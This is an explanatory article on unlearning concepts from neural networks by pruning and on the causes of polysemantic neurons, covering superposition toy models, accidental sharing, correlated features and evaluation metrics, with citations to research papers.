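# Polysemantic neurons and the cost of unlearning by pruning

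## What does it mean to unlearn a concept by pruning?

Unlearning by pruning removes a concept or skill from a trained neural network. Engineers find the parts that produce it and set them permanently to zero. The target may be a painter's style, nudity, or the ability to write computer code, and the usual motives are copyright, privacy and fear of misuse. The method takes little computation and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. But many parts serve several concepts at once, so removing them also damages abilities the engineers meant to keep. The best-known example is the *polysemantic neuron*, which responds to several unrelated concepts.

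### What there is to prune

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of units called *neurons*, and each connection between two units has a *weight*, a number set during training. For each input, the network multiplies the numbers coming into a neuron by the weights on their connections, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. After training, the weights stay the same while the activations vary with the input.

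Large language models consist mainly of two kinds of layer, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain both kinds too. An attention layer moves information between positions: for each word of a text it computes how relevant other words are and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately, in two steps:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

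Here x is the layer's input, a list of numbers; W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is the non-linear function. The entries of h are the activations of the layer's hidden neurons. Row j of W₁ determines what makes neuron j respond, and column j of W₂ determines what neuron j adds to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, describes attention as mostly routing information, and feed-forward layers as often transforming it and retrieving facts. This is one reason people who want to remove a concept tend to look in the feed-forward layers first.

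A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, into three components. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoiser starts from random noise in a compressed version of the image. At each step, it uses the prompt to predict which part of its input is noise, and the system subtracts some of that noise. A decoder then expands the result into a picture. Pruning experiments typically run 50 steps, and the denoiser uses the same weights in every step, so deleting any of them affects all 50 steps of each picture, whatever the picture shows.

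### Forgetting on purpose

Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples. The examples to remove form the *forget set*, and those to keep form the *retain set*. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone as the reference point. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and for a concept such as "golf ball" nobody could list all the training examples that contributed to it. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) therefore uses the word more loosely, to mean removing ability on a dataset that exemplifies some skill or behaviour. The forget set is then a sample of what the network should no longer do, and the retain set is a sample of what it should still do.

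The looser sense of unlearning doesn't include a retrained reference model, which researchers could use to measure how well a network that had never seen a golf ball draws eggs or golf courses. Without one, they compare the altered network with the original and count every loss as *collateral damage*, including losses that retraining without golf balls would also have caused.

Most unlearning methods work by fine-tuning, which means training the model further in many small steps. The training aims to lower a sum of two terms, one that falls as the model gets worse on the forget set and one that falls as it gets better on the retain set. Some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original weights. In an image generator, fine-tuning typically adjusts the weights until the noise prediction for "Van Gogh" matches the one the original model made for "artist". Fine-tuning can repair damage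 as it removes a concept, because the retain examples influence every step. Plain pruning only sets chosen parts of the model to zero, without any repair, but it is faster. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) report in *Forget-It-All* that one fine-tuning method needed 24.7 hours of graphics-processor time to unlearn a single concept, while their own pruning method needed 0.024 hours, or under two minutes.

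A filter blocks certain prompts or finished pictures and leaves the network unchanged, so the ability is still there for anyone who gets round the filter. Someone with a copy of the model can switch the filter off, which is why Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, count permanence among the advantages of pruning. But a filter can be limited to cases where a golf ball turns up, whereas a pruned neuron is missing for every input. Most of the trouble with pruning follows from this difference.

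### The golf ball

Suppose a company wants its image generator to stop drawing golf balls. Deng and colleagues' method begins with pairs of prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table". The engineers run the generator on both prompts, measure how strongly each candidate part of the generator contributes to each image, and mark the parts that contribute clearly more when the golf ball is there. Then they prune the marked parts by setting them to zero. The generator now draws a table with no ball on it, but it may also draw other things less well. When Deng and colleagues pruned every part that was sensitive to at least one of the objects they wanted to remove, including golf balls, image quality dropped severely.

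This can happen because the comparison covers only prompts for golf balls and tables. A part that responds more to golf balls than to tables may also be active when the generator draws an egg, the moon or a street lamp.

### Three ways of being shared

If deleting a part harms other concepts, the part was in some sense shared. The word covers three quite different situations.

A network may pack unrelated features into a single neuron, so that the neuron responds to golf balls and also, say, to trombones. Only such a neuron is polysemantic in the strict sense. Barez and colleagues require that it activate strongly for two distinct concepts and that tampering with it change the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

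A neuron can also be one that the model uses for every output. A neuron that helps draw outlines or shading will respond to golf balls because it responds to nearly everything. Deng and colleagues call such parts "concept-agnostic", and their method identifies them by counting how many of the target concepts activate them.

Finally, two related concepts may have a real part in common. The clearest evidence comes from Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments, generated 500 images of each, and used an image classifier to check whether each image showed the intended concept. After they erased "English springer", a kind of spaniel, the model produced recognisable images of the other four dog breeds much less often, while nearly all the other concepts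 stayed about the same. The exceptions were bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes, which got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had produced recognisable images of these two only about 60 per cent of the time, against nearly 100 per cent for the other concepts.

Erasing a concept can damage closely related concepts even without pruning, as Bui and colleagues found when they erased concepts by adjusting weights. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six other erasure methods, none of which uses pruning. Accuracy on the concepts that should have survived fell from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 68 per cent, with the largest drops for the concepts closest to the erased one. Chavhan and colleagues saw the same effect with pruning, where removing the English springer also removed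 a few related dog breeds.

The remedy differs in each case. If the network has packed unrelated features into one neuron, a more precise method might separate them. Neurons that do general processing can be left in place, provided someone can identify them. But many of the features that identify an English springer also identify an English setter, so there may be nothing to separate, and even a perfect method might have to make the network worse at recognising one breed in order to remove the other.

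The pattern of damage can suggest its cause. Losing closely related concepts suggests that they share a component with the erased one, losing concepts of every kind suggests damage to general machinery, and losing scattered, unrelated concepts suggests that the pruned neurons were polysemantic. This evidence is not conclusive, as the bell cotes and oboes show, because a concept that the model could barely draw before pruning may fail after the slightest disturbance, even if it shares no particular neuron with the erased concept.

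### When "neuron" means a weight

Pruning papers use "neuron" to mean different things. Pochinkov and Schoots prune hidden units. To delete one from a feed-forward layer, they zero its bias and all the weights into and out of it. *ConceptPrune* and *Forget-It-All* also use the term "neurons" for what they prune, but they remove single weights. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan and colleagues use "weight neurons" to mean individual entries of the weight matrix W₂, and note that these differ from the neurons in a layer's output. In *Forget-It-All*, Deng and colleagues score each connection between an input channel and an output channel, and call the connection a neuron.

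In a hypothetical feed-forward layer with 1,000 hidden neurons and 250 outputs, W₂ holds 250,000 weights. *ConceptPrune* ranks the weights separately for each output, so cutting the top 1 per cent would remove up to ten connections per output, or 2,500 in all. These could be all the outgoing connections of the same ten neurons, in which case the cut would effectively delete those neurons. They could also be scattered across the layer, so that each of the 1,000 neurons loses two or three of its 250 connections and none is deleted.

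Chavhan and colleagues report pruning about 0.12 per cent of the model's weights, and Deng and colleagues report pruning under 0.3 per cent of "neurons". Both figures count connections, so neither can be compared with a percentage of hidden units. These experiments also don't directly test how polysemantic the hidden neurons are, since a weight has no activation of its own. They show whether a connection matters to several concepts, which is a related question.

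### Measuring what the network lost

The basic test of forgetting in an image generator is to prompt the altered model for the erased object and run the pictures through an image classifier, commonly ResNet-50. The share that the classifier still recognises is the *forgetting accuracy*, and lower is better. The same test on objects the model should still be able to generate gives the *preserving accuracy*. The original model's scores vary by object. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the classifier recognised 98.2 per cent of the original model's golf balls but only 67.6 per cent of its cassette players.

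A low forgetting accuracy proves little by itself, since a generator that produced only grey noise would also score zero. It also measures only the generated images. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering more than 200 concepts, raises the concern that existing measures may count a concept as removed when the model has only hidden it.

Two further numbers measure general quality. One is the *CLIP score*, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, using a separate network trained on images and their captions. Researchers usually compute it on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A loss of one or two points is substantial, since the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores about 31.4 and a pruned version whose image quality Deng and colleagues call poor still scored 28.3. The CLIP score can also test whether an artistic style has been erased. After erasing Monet, a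 low score on a prompt naming Monet counts as success.

*FID*, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares a large batch of generated images with a large batch of real ones. A recognition network processes both batches, and FID measures the distance between the resulting sets of activations, using their averages and how they vary together. Lower is better, and unaltered Stable Diffusion scores around 14 in the pruning papers. Because FID describes a whole batch, it would hardly change if a model lost the ability to generate oboes.

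For language models, the usual measures are accuracy in predicting the next token and *perplexity*, which measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Successful unlearning raises perplexity on the forget set and leaves it unchanged on the retain set.

Almost any method can forget more by damaging more of the model, so it is hard to judge how selective a method is from a single pair of forgetting and retention scores. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, compared twelve methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion under the same conditions and found significant trade-offs between erasure and image quality, which the inconsistent tests of earlier papers had obscured. A *forget-retain trade-off curve* shows how much retained ability is lost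 as more is forgotten. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the feed-forward neurons of several language models in 50 steps of 2 per cent each, choosing neurons that were more active on computer code than on general text. After each step they plotted the drop in accuracy on code against the drop on general text. A method that damaged both equally would trace the diagonal, and the further a curve rises above the diagonal, the more selective the pruning.

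The largest OPT model tested (a language model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters) lost around 35 per cent of its accuracy on code and 5 per cent on general text. When the loss on code reached 80 per cent, the loss on general text reached 20 per cent. Each further point lost on code therefore came with, on average, more than twice as much loss on general text as before. Perplexity rose 64-fold on code while it doubled on general text, which means that uncertainty per token increased by six bits on code and one bit on general text.

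Deng and colleagues combine forgetting and preservation into one score, the harmonic mean of the preserving accuracy and the share of the target that the model no longer draws. The harmonic mean is low if either value is low. A generator that preserves 90 per cent and forgets only 10 per cent would have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. The score still gives forgetting and preservation equal weight, and a painter suing over a copied style might weigh them differently from the generator's other users.

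## Why does one neuron respond to many concepts?

The image classifier ResNet-50 has a neuron near its output that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Dreyer and colleagues found both neurons, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) presents them as typical of what people find when they try to interpret single neurons.

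Polysemantic neurons have several possible explanations, with different consequences for pruning. If the network has too few neurons for its features, the features might not need to share neurons in a wider network. If two features ended up on one neuron by chance during training, different training might separate them. If the features are already separate but their directions don't align with individual neurons, engineers could delete units other than neurons, without widening or retraining the network.

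### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with m neurons are a list of m numbers. They can be pictured as an arrow in a space of m dimensions, with one axis for each neuron. Most of the explanations assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in this space, and that the arrows add up when several features are present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the list of activations, fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input, wᵢ is its feature direction, and d is the number of features. The best-known evidence comes from the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

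A neuron's activation is one entry of this sum, so the neuron responds to every feature whose direction has a sizeable entry in the same position. If two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of the two neurons responds to one feature. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first neuron responds to both. Explaining polysemantic neurons therefore means explaining why feature directions don't all run along the axes.

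The *dot product* of two directions, written wᵢ·wⱼ, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how much the directions overlap, and it is zero when they are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions that are all orthogonal to one another. If a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

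### Why overlap can pay

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such overlap. They trained very small networks on artificial data so that they knew exactly which features existed. Each input x is a list of n features. Feature i is zero with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ. This setup imitates three properties they believe real data has: most features are absent from most inputs, there are more useful features than neurons, and some features matter more than others. For instance, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, and a floppy-ear detector is more useful than most to a network that classifies dog breeds.

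The network has to squeeze the n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the feature directions wᵢ, and Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by importance:

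L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Multiplying out the two steps shows what goes into the reconstruction of a single feature:

xᵢ′ = ReLU( |wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal. The second is *interference*, the contribution of every other present feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. The constant bᵢ is the bias.

Without the ReLU, overlap is never worthwhile. The loss then behaves roughly like

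Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as more features get a full-length direction, and the second rises as directions overlap. Such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the others. The ReLU changes the balance by removing negative interference. If only feature i is present and wᵢ·wⱼ is negative, the network correctly reconstructs feature j as zero. A slightly negative bias can also cancel small amounts of positive interference, but it weakens the signal too.

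The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and the network has only one number to store them in. It could store the first and always reconstruct the second as zero, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could give them opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read the first feature from positive values of h and the second from negative ones. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network reconstructs both as absent, so the expected error is 2p². If each feature is present in one input out of a hundred, dropping one gives an expected error of 0.01, while overlapping them gives 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller. Overlap has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

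Three features can fit into two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has a dot product of −½, so a feature that is present alone produces only negative interference on the other two. The ReLU removes this interference, and the reconstruction is exact. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no features present.

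### From a few clean features to many overlapping ones

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, what it stored depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon, which added some positive interference.

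The way a network stores features can change abruptly as the features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension, varying how often both were present and making the second from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. The networks either dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions. A calculation reproduces the sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly as features become rarer, but the best arrangement switches when the loss of another falls below its own. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change, such as ice melting.

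In this toy model, correlations between features also affect which ones overlap. Features that rarely occur together tend to end up in opposite directions, where their interference does the least harm. This would fit the neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars, since few photographs contain both.

The number of almost orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Near-orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee that a network can read the features back when several are present at once, but Shi and colleagues review results on when this is possible. If at most k out of d possible features are present at the same time, a suitable encoding with a decoder that exploits sparsity needs a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(d/k). Decoding with a single linear map requires nearly k². In both cases, the required number of dimensions grows only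 logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer could in principle hold many times more features than it has neurons. These guarantees depend on properties of W that a trained network need not have.

This does not yet explain polysemantic neurons. In the toy model nothing happens to h between compression and reconstruction, so rotating all the feature directions together leaves the outputs unchanged. If O is a rotation, W can be replaced with OW because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The individual entries of h therefore have no special meaning. In a feed-forward layer, however, each hidden neuron has its own non-linear function, so a rotation would change what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes in such a layer a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis gives training some reason to align features with neurons, though training may not do so.

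Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons, keeping the best of 1,000 trained networks for each level of sparsity. When features were often present, each neuron responded to one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and at intermediate levels of sparsity the same network contained both kinds. However, the task doesn't require the hidden ReLU, and training will bypass it if possible. They avoided this problem in a further experiment by having the network compute the absolute value of each input, which needs a ReLU. They found that a network can also do simple computations like this on overlapping features, but they consider it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

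### Dividing up the dimensions

The toy experiments leave open how much overlap each feature should have. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat it as a problem of dividing a fixed budget. They define the *capacity* of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. The result lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Two features in opposite directions have ½ each, three at 120 degrees have ⅔ each, and five in a pentagon have ⅖ each. The capacities of all features can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

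The loss is lowest when each additional bit of capacity goes to the feature that reduces the loss most. When the capacity runs out, all the features that have a fraction of a dimension must have the same marginal benefit, because otherwise moving some capacity from one to another would reduce the loss further. Features whose marginal benefit is still above this level when they have a whole dimension keep the whole dimension, and features whose marginal benefit is below it even when they have no capacity get none.

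Features end up with fractions of a dimension if returns diminish, because splitting a dimension between two features makes sense when the second half would help a feature less than the first half did. If the second half would help more, it is better to give one feature the whole dimension.

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network whose neurons square their inputs. It has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Its expected loss is

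(k − 1) Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first part measures how badly the network represents the real features, and the second measures interference. The number k is the *kurtosis* of the features, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. The higher it is, the less interference matters by comparison. The best capacities are

Cᵢ = ( (k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2 ) / (k − 3)

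with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. λ is the common marginal benefit, set so that the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The formula applies when k is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At or below 3 there is no sharing, and the most important features take one dimension each.

If each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs and then takes a random value in a range around zero, the kurtosis k is 36. With two neurons and four features of importance 10, 1, 1 and 0.01, the formula assigns capacities of 1, ½, ½ and 0. The most important feature has its own dimension, the two features of importance 1 share the other, and the network does not represent the last. Features share a dimension when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, so the most important shared feature can be up to 17.5 times as important as the least important shared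 one. If features are present in only 1 per cent of inputs, this ratio rises to about 90.

On this account, concepts are most likely to share a dimension when they matter enough for the network to represent them but not enough to each get their own. Many targets of unlearning, such as one painter's style or a single kind of object, could well be in that middle range, although nobody can directly measure the importance vᵢ of a concept like "golf ball" in a real image generator.

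The two toy models also differ in how many features share dimensions with one another. In Elhage and colleagues' model, features often form small groups, such as opposite pairs, that don't interfere with other groups. In the squaring network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group. Small groups allow a choice of axes in which each neuron mixes only a few features, but with a large group every neuron mixes many. Scherlis and colleagues suspect that a network's design affects the size of the groups.

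### Sharing by accident

In both of these accounts, concepts share neurons because there aren't enough neurons to go around. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) found that this also happens when there are plenty of neurons.

A network starts training with random weights, so by chance one neuron will be slightly better aligned with a given feature than the others. Training strengthens that link. If training also favours sparse activations, the strongest link grows while the others weaken, until a single neuron represents the feature. But the same neuron may happen to start with the strongest link to two unrelated features, say dogs and aeroplanes, and it can end up representing both.

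*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same work, analyses a network much like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, except that it has at least as many neurons (m) as features (n), each training input contains exactly one feature, and training penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same strength, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Weights above a threshold grow and those below it shrink, until each feature depends on one neuron.

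The expected number of polysemantic neurons can be estimated by counting pairs of features. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs, and the chance that both features in a pair start out most strongly linked to the same neuron is 1/m. In half of these cases, the two links have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one loses its strong link to the neuron. In the other half, the links have opposite signs, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and both features can keep sharing the neuron. That leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons with 256 neurons in total, and still four with 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed well with the formula.

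A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together in the training data. If they sometimes did, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. The researchers agreed that this mattered but thought the assumption was fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also acknowledged that modern networks rarely use the penalty they used, though the later paper shows that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. The model is also limited because its neurons can take negative values, which is how a single neuron distinguishes dogs from aeroplanes. A hidden neuron with a ReLU can't output negative values, so in a real network something else, such as their context, would have to distinguish the two.

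Noise may also produce polysemantic neurons by encouraging redundancy, which Marshall and Kirchner (2024) describe as a possible cause in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*. Many networks are trained with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons at each training step. A feature that depends on one neuron would often disappear, so it is safer to spread each feature over several. If many features are spread this way, their sets of neurons are likely to overlap. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists redundancy among the main hypotheses for why neurons are polysemantic.

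### When overlap is useful

Real features are seldom independent. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how such correlations affect the arrangement of features and found that interference between related features can improve reconstruction.

They used the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues but trained it on real text. Each input recorded which words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, out of the 10,000 most frequent words excluding ones such as "the". Because the features were words, the researchers knew the features and how they were correlated.

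A network without a ReLU shows most simply why interference can help. Suppose the network has m dimensions and the features are so strongly correlated that they vary in only m independent ways. The network can then reconstruct all the features perfectly even though their directions overlap. Once averages have been subtracted, the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ. Feature i's own direction has length less than 1 and supplies only part of the signal, and the related features supply the rest. Word counts from real text come close enough to this condition for the effect to matter. Adding a ReLU can remove much of the interference that doesn't help.

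In the trained network, the months formed a circle, with neighbouring months close together, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. Seasonal words lay near the months they go with. The presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", and when a passage listed all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled out. No two months were orthogonal, yet a purely linear readout recovered 98 per cent of their variance. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout can never recover more than half the variance of two independent features stored in opposite directions.

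For some words, the network's reconstruction depended almost completely on the neighbouring words. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members very poorly when each was the only word in the input, but fairly well in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles".

A network with 800 dimensions contained both kinds of overlap. By the researchers' criterion, a linear readout worked for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear one. Useful overlap was most common where dimensions were scarce or where training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors this overlap because giving every feature a direction of full length requires a total squared weight of about the number of features, whereas exploiting correlations can reduce this to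 the number of dimensions.

In the standard toy model, overlap is a drawback that results from a lack of space. In this experiment, overlap reflects which concepts tend to occur together, and a network that kept December and Christmas fully apart would need more dimensions or larger weights to do as well. A concept targeted for unlearning may therefore overlap with related ones, as when a model got worse at other dog breeds after researchers erased the English springer. The experiment is simple, though, since it ignores word order and the network only has to reproduce its input.

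### Sharing without superposition

Neurons can also be polysemantic when no two feature directions overlap. If two features each have their own neuron, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, and rotating them back recovers each feature perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, not by how single neurons behave.

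*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity as a basic consequence of being able to describe the same point in many coordinate systems, though it acknowledges that non-linear functions encourage features to line up with neurons to some extent. How well this explanation applies depends on the part of the network. In the output of a feed-forward layer, y, no axis is special, so there is no reason to expect each unit to represent a single concept. The hidden neurons h do have a privileged basis, but the pressure to align with it can be weak when features are rare. Misalignment of two features may matter only on inputs that contain both, and these may be so few that random variation in training outweighs their effect.

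Sometimes the computation itself calls for mixing. To multiply two numbers x and y, a network with one hidden layer can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximate each square with a few neurons. Some neurons then respond to x + y and others to x − y. Someone who changes x and y one at a time will find that every neuron responds to both, although there are only two quantities to represent and nothing is in superposition. One could say that x + y and x − y are the true features and that the observer was looking for the wrong ones. In language models, the observer may also be misled by words with several meanings, a possibility that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises.

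A network might also represent some features non-linearly, so that they don't correspond to directions. But rotation and mixed computations seem to explain neurons that combine a few related quantities better than they explain a neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

### What would remove the sharing?

If neurons are shared for lack of space, a wider layer should help, but only once it has about as many neurons as there are features worth representing. The squares of all the overlaps between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With 1,000 features, this minimum is 3,000 for 250 neurons, 1,000 for 500 neurons, and zero for 1,000 neurons. However, a wider network may use the new space for features it previously ignored. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy model far more features than it had dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions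 doubled the number of features it learned, so each still had the same fraction of a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues' formula suggests the same, since adding neurons lowers λ, and with it the importance a feature needs to be represented at all.

Widening the network does even less to prevent accidental sharing. By the n²/4m estimate, 1,000 features would need 250,000 neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, useful overlap faded as the network grew, at different rates for different groups of words. The representations of months became nearly orthogonal while those of Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly pattern.

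When a neuron comes to represent several features by accident, the natural remedy is to change the training. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will take over one of the features. The paper doesn't test this. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) offers some support for changing the training, since the starting value of the biases in its small networks determined whether training produced more or less polysemantic neurons. Sharing is harder to train away when it lowers the loss. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on inputs altered to cause errors, which penalises interference between features. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required alterations 80 per cent as large as the inputs,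 which they considered unreasonable.

If the features are orthogonal but rotated relative to the neurons, a different choice of axes solves the problem completely. Engineers could find the rotation, delete one direction and leave all the others intact. No rotation can separate features in superposition, because there are more features than axes. Describing each one separately takes more directions than the layer has neurons. Sparse autoencoders try to learn such a list, but having the list wouldn't make the directions orthogonal.

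Researchers can't easily tell which of these cases applies to a given neuron. Shi and colleagues point out that a polysemantic response isn't enough to identify its cause, and that even a complete set of labels for a layer's neurons wouldn't be enough to determine how many features the layer represents or how their directions are arranged. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions, and in a real network they don't start with a list of the features. *Incidental polysemanticity* left open how much of the sharing in real networks is necessary and how much is accidental, and whether the finished network contains enough information to tell.

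## Are the concepts a neuron responds to really unrelated?

Several studies from 2026 question whether the concepts that share a neuron are unrelated, as most explanations of polysemantic neurons assume. The answer affects how much a more precise pruning method could help.

The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Similarly, a neuron in a small one-layer language model responds to academic citations, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text.

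### How researchers count a neuron's meanings

The simplest test is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for a common theme. This can miss a second concept that activates the neuron more weakly. *Curve Detectors*, another early study of InceptionV1, therefore examined images at several levels of activation. It concluded that the neurons that respond to curves have no meaningful second function, and that if one existed, it would have to be rare.

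Nobody can examine every neuron in a whole language model by hand. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and score how well the explanation accounted for the neuron's activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8. But a low score doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic. The neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for, or GPT-4 might have explained it badly, as OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

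*Sparse probing* is a method for finding the neurons that indicate a given concept. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it to the study of language-model neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained a simple classifier to detect a known feature of a text, such as being in French, from the activations of only k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model may have a dedicated French neuron. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread over several neurons. They tested more than 100 features in seven models. Early layers tended to represent features such as the phrase "social security" with combinations of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers had seemingly dedicated neurons for broader features such as the language of a text. However, researchers can only probe for features they have chosen in advance, so a neuron that indicates French perfectly may also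 respond to a feature they didn't test.

### Words with two senses

A neuron that seems polysemantic because it responds to texts about both lenders and riversides could be responding to the word "bank" in both. Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa investigated this possibility in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, using 407 nouns and verbs that each have at least two clearly different senses. They took sentences from a collection in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and ran them through nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations of the feed-forward neurons at the chosen word and measured how similar the activations were between pairs of sentences.

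Some pairs used the same word in the same sense, and some used it in two different senses. Others used two synonyms, or two unrelated words. In all nine models, activations were more similar when the sentences shared only a word than when they shared only a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa expressed the size of the difference as a ratio:

R = (M_word − M_sense) / (M_both − M_neither)

Each M is the average similarity for one group of pairs, which share only the word, only the sense, both or neither. If sharing the word raises similarity by a, sharing the sense raises it by b, and the two effects add up, which a check showed to be roughly true, then R equals (a − b)/(a + b). In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's form accounted for about 87 per cent of the combined effect in the first layer and 65 per cent in the last.

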